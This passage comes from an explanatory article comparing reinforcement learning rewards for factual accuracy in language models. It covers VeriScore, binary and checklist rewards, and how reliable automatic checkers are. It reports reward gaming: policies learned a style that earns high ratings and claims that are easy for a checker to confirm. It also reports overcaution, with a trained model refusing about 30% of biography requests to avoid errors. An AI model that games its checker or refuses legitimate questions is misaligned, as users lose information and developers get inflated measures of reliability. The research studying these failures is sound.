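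For question answering from documents, a serious limitation of the reward is that it penalises only contradictions. An invented detail that no passage mentions still earns the full point, so the earlier sentence about Merck would pass. Song and colleagues' annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that the results supported 176, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Requiring support would reject 144 of these claims, while penalising only contradictions would reject about nine. A developer who wants faithful answers therefore needs a rule that requires support.

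### Does a coarse reward work after all?

In the earlier ten-sentence example, an all-or-nothing score contained less information than the fraction of correct sentences. Yet the binary reward did better here, which seems to contradict the claim that coarse signals are an obstacle.

The experiment changed several things at once, however. The binary reward has only two values, but it also checks for contradictions instead of support and reads the whole answer in one pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to separate these changes. When they turned VeriScore into a two-valued reward with a pass mark of 0.5, the answers still lost quality. When they kept the whole-answer check but used a rating from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in a style that earned high ratings. The two-valued scale and the whole-answer check therefore both seem to matter. However, a pass mark of 0.5 accepts answers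 in which half of the claims are unsupported, so the experiment didn't test an all-or-nothing VeriScore.

An independent comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), found no clear winner. It trained four models with each reward and measured $F_1@K$, which counts coverage as well as precision. It also tested a third method, calibration-aware generation.

This method trains the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the answer. VeriScore supplies the training labels, and a step is labeled "reliable" when the evidence supports at least a fraction τ of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the marked reasoning and the rewritten answer. The table shows average scores on five tests.

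| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither clearly helped the two smaller Qwen models. Gains in precision may have reduced coverage, which lowers the score on this measure. Calibration-aware generation, which uses labels for separate steps, did better with all four models. That is some evidence for finer signals, but the method also differs in that GPT-5 rewrites the answers. VeriScore was used both to label the training data and to measure the results, which may also have helped calibration-aware generation.

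The method also worked when the prompt contained retrieved documents. On two of the tests, the documents raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 55.6 to 78.8, and calibration-aware training then raised it to 81.4, a much smaller gain.

These results weaken the claim that a developer needs a detailed signal, but they don't show that a coarse signal is just as good, because neither reinforcement learning reward scored sentences separately. They are consistent with the earlier estimate that one score per answer achieves about half of the possible gain, and that extra answers can make up some of the rest.

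GRPO gets no training signal from the binary reward when every answer in a group earns the same score, and more compute can only partly overcome this limit. If 35% of ten-sentence answers are free of errors, a group of eight will contain no error-free answer 3% of the time. If 1.5% of 40-sentence answers are free of errors, this will happen 89% of the time. A reward for long reports would need to give partial credit or score smaller parts.

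### Paying for coverage

A strict check encourages a policy to give less information, even when the prompt includes documents. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models partly on questions about long web documents. The reward was 1 if the document supported every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for too little information.

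On FACTS Grounding, a test with supplied documents, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 47% to 79%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. The share of individual claims that were supported rose from 84% to 93%, so the policy became more accurate. If errors were independent, this improvement would account for roughly three fifths of the gain in error-free answers, and the drop in claims per answer would account for the rest.

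The penalty for minimal answers was probably too small. A detailed answer scores at most 0.2 more than a minimal one, so extra detail increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of an error by less than 20 percentage points. The researchers had also removed the drift penalty that helped keep answers informative in the binary experiment.

The policy also began to refuse long-form questions. Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of requests for biographies. The evaluation counts a refusal as correct because it contains no claims. For short-form questions, the same researchers gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. A policy that maximises this reward should answer whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. A medical service might set the reward for refusing much higher, so that the policy answers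 only when it is fairly sure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to specify what a good answer should contain. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and a third model merged the two lists. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{if the answer covers every required point} \end{cases}$$

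If the list has no optional points, covering all the required ones earns 0.8. The full reward is $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{rel}}$, where *G* is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and $R_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers that answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: answers with no unsupported sentence | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek-R1 8B: answers with no unsupported sentence | DeepSeek-R1 8B: coverage |
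|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| Support, amount of detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 49.6% | 0.223 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 49.9% | 0.457 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 38.2% | 0.461 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |

Rewarding support alone made answers more reliable but left out more of the requested information, while rewarding the checklist alone made answers more complete but less reliable. For the DeepSeek model, adding the checklist to the reward for support nearly tripled coverage and barely reduced reliability. For Qwen, it erased most of the gain in reliability. The researchers recommend the version with all three parts because it also improved both models on creative writing and on a separate checklist test.

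This reward still strongly favors cautious answers. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence can score at most 0.5, which a supported answer gets even if it covers none of the points. In early runs that rewarded only support, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers now give very short answers a fixed penalty of 0.2.

### A checker repeats its mistakes

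Human annotators differ, so some of their mistakes cancel out over many labels. A single automatic checker repeats the same mistakes across answers. If it misses changes of emphasis, such as "good pictures" becoming "best pictures", it will miss them thousands of times, and training will not discourage the policy from making them.

Automatic checkers make mistakes, as the LLM judge did on TRIVIA+, and two judges can disagree widely about the same text. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash rated 19% of the answers from the DeepSeek model trained only on checklists as fully supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 39% as fully supported. A developer who used only GPT-OSS-120B would think the model was about twice as reliable as Gemini's ratings suggest.

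Tian and colleagues tested whether their gains were real by hiring people to count the errors:

| | People: before → after | FActScore: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58% → 85% | 67% → 92% |
| Medical answers | 66% → 84% | 53% → 81% |

For biographies, the gains measured by people and by FActScore were about the same size. For medical answers, the gain was 18 points when measured by people and 27 when measured by FActScore. The training clearly helped, but the checker overstated the improvement in the more technical field. The policy may have learned to write claims that are easy for the checker to confirm, or the checker may have wrongly rejected many of the original model's correct claims.

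Using several checkers can remove some mistakes. Suppose two metrics each choose the wrong summary in 20% of pairs, independently. They will agree on 68% of the pairs, and about 6% of those labels will be wrong. In the summarisation study, the two metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, close to the 32% in this example. Discarding those pairs improved the trained model in 11 of 16 comparisons and made it slightly worse in the other five. But if both metrics miss the same kind of error, they will agree on the wrong label, and the filter will keep it.

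Developers can also test a policy with a different checker from the one that trained it. For its final evaluation, Meta used other models to run VeriScore and replaced the small training judge with GPT-4o. This makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting one model's quirks. The method itself can still cause errors, such as marking a true claim false because the search didn't find the right page. In later reproductions by Amatya and colleagues, most factual training methods brought no significant gain, which is another reason to be cautious about all of these results.

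### What people still label

Much of this research comes from companies. Meta developed the VeriScore-based reward, and Wang and colleagues did both of their studies at Xiaomi and Peking University. None of these projects used human preferences to decide which answers were factual. Their models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the studies show what company researchers are testing, but not how the companies train their largest products.

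Human annotators now check the automatic evaluator instead of labelling the training data. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 50 claims before using a model for the task. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.73, so the task was clear enough to automate. Meta's researchers didn't have people check their final results because it would have cost $4 per answer. That is a weak reason for a company, since checking 200 answers would cost only $800 and could reveal a gap like the one in Tian and colleagues' medical results.

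Specialised fields need experts for this work. Tian and colleagues' evaluators checked medical answers against a Wikipedia article, which can show that an answer matches the article but not that it is sound medical advice. An expert might notice that the article is out of date or that the answer omits a dangerous exception. Language models wrote the checklists in the 2026 study, so the checklists could also leave out a point that a doctor would consider essential.

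People also have to settle cases where the meaning of "supported" is disputable. FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly meet these conditions. Even so, of the 30 supposed errors by the search engine Perplexity that they examined, five were subjective statements, one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three were the annotators' mistakes.

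An automatic checker can apply a rule more consistently than a group of annotators, but someone still has to choose the rule. A few hundred carefully labelled examples can then show whether the checker follows it.
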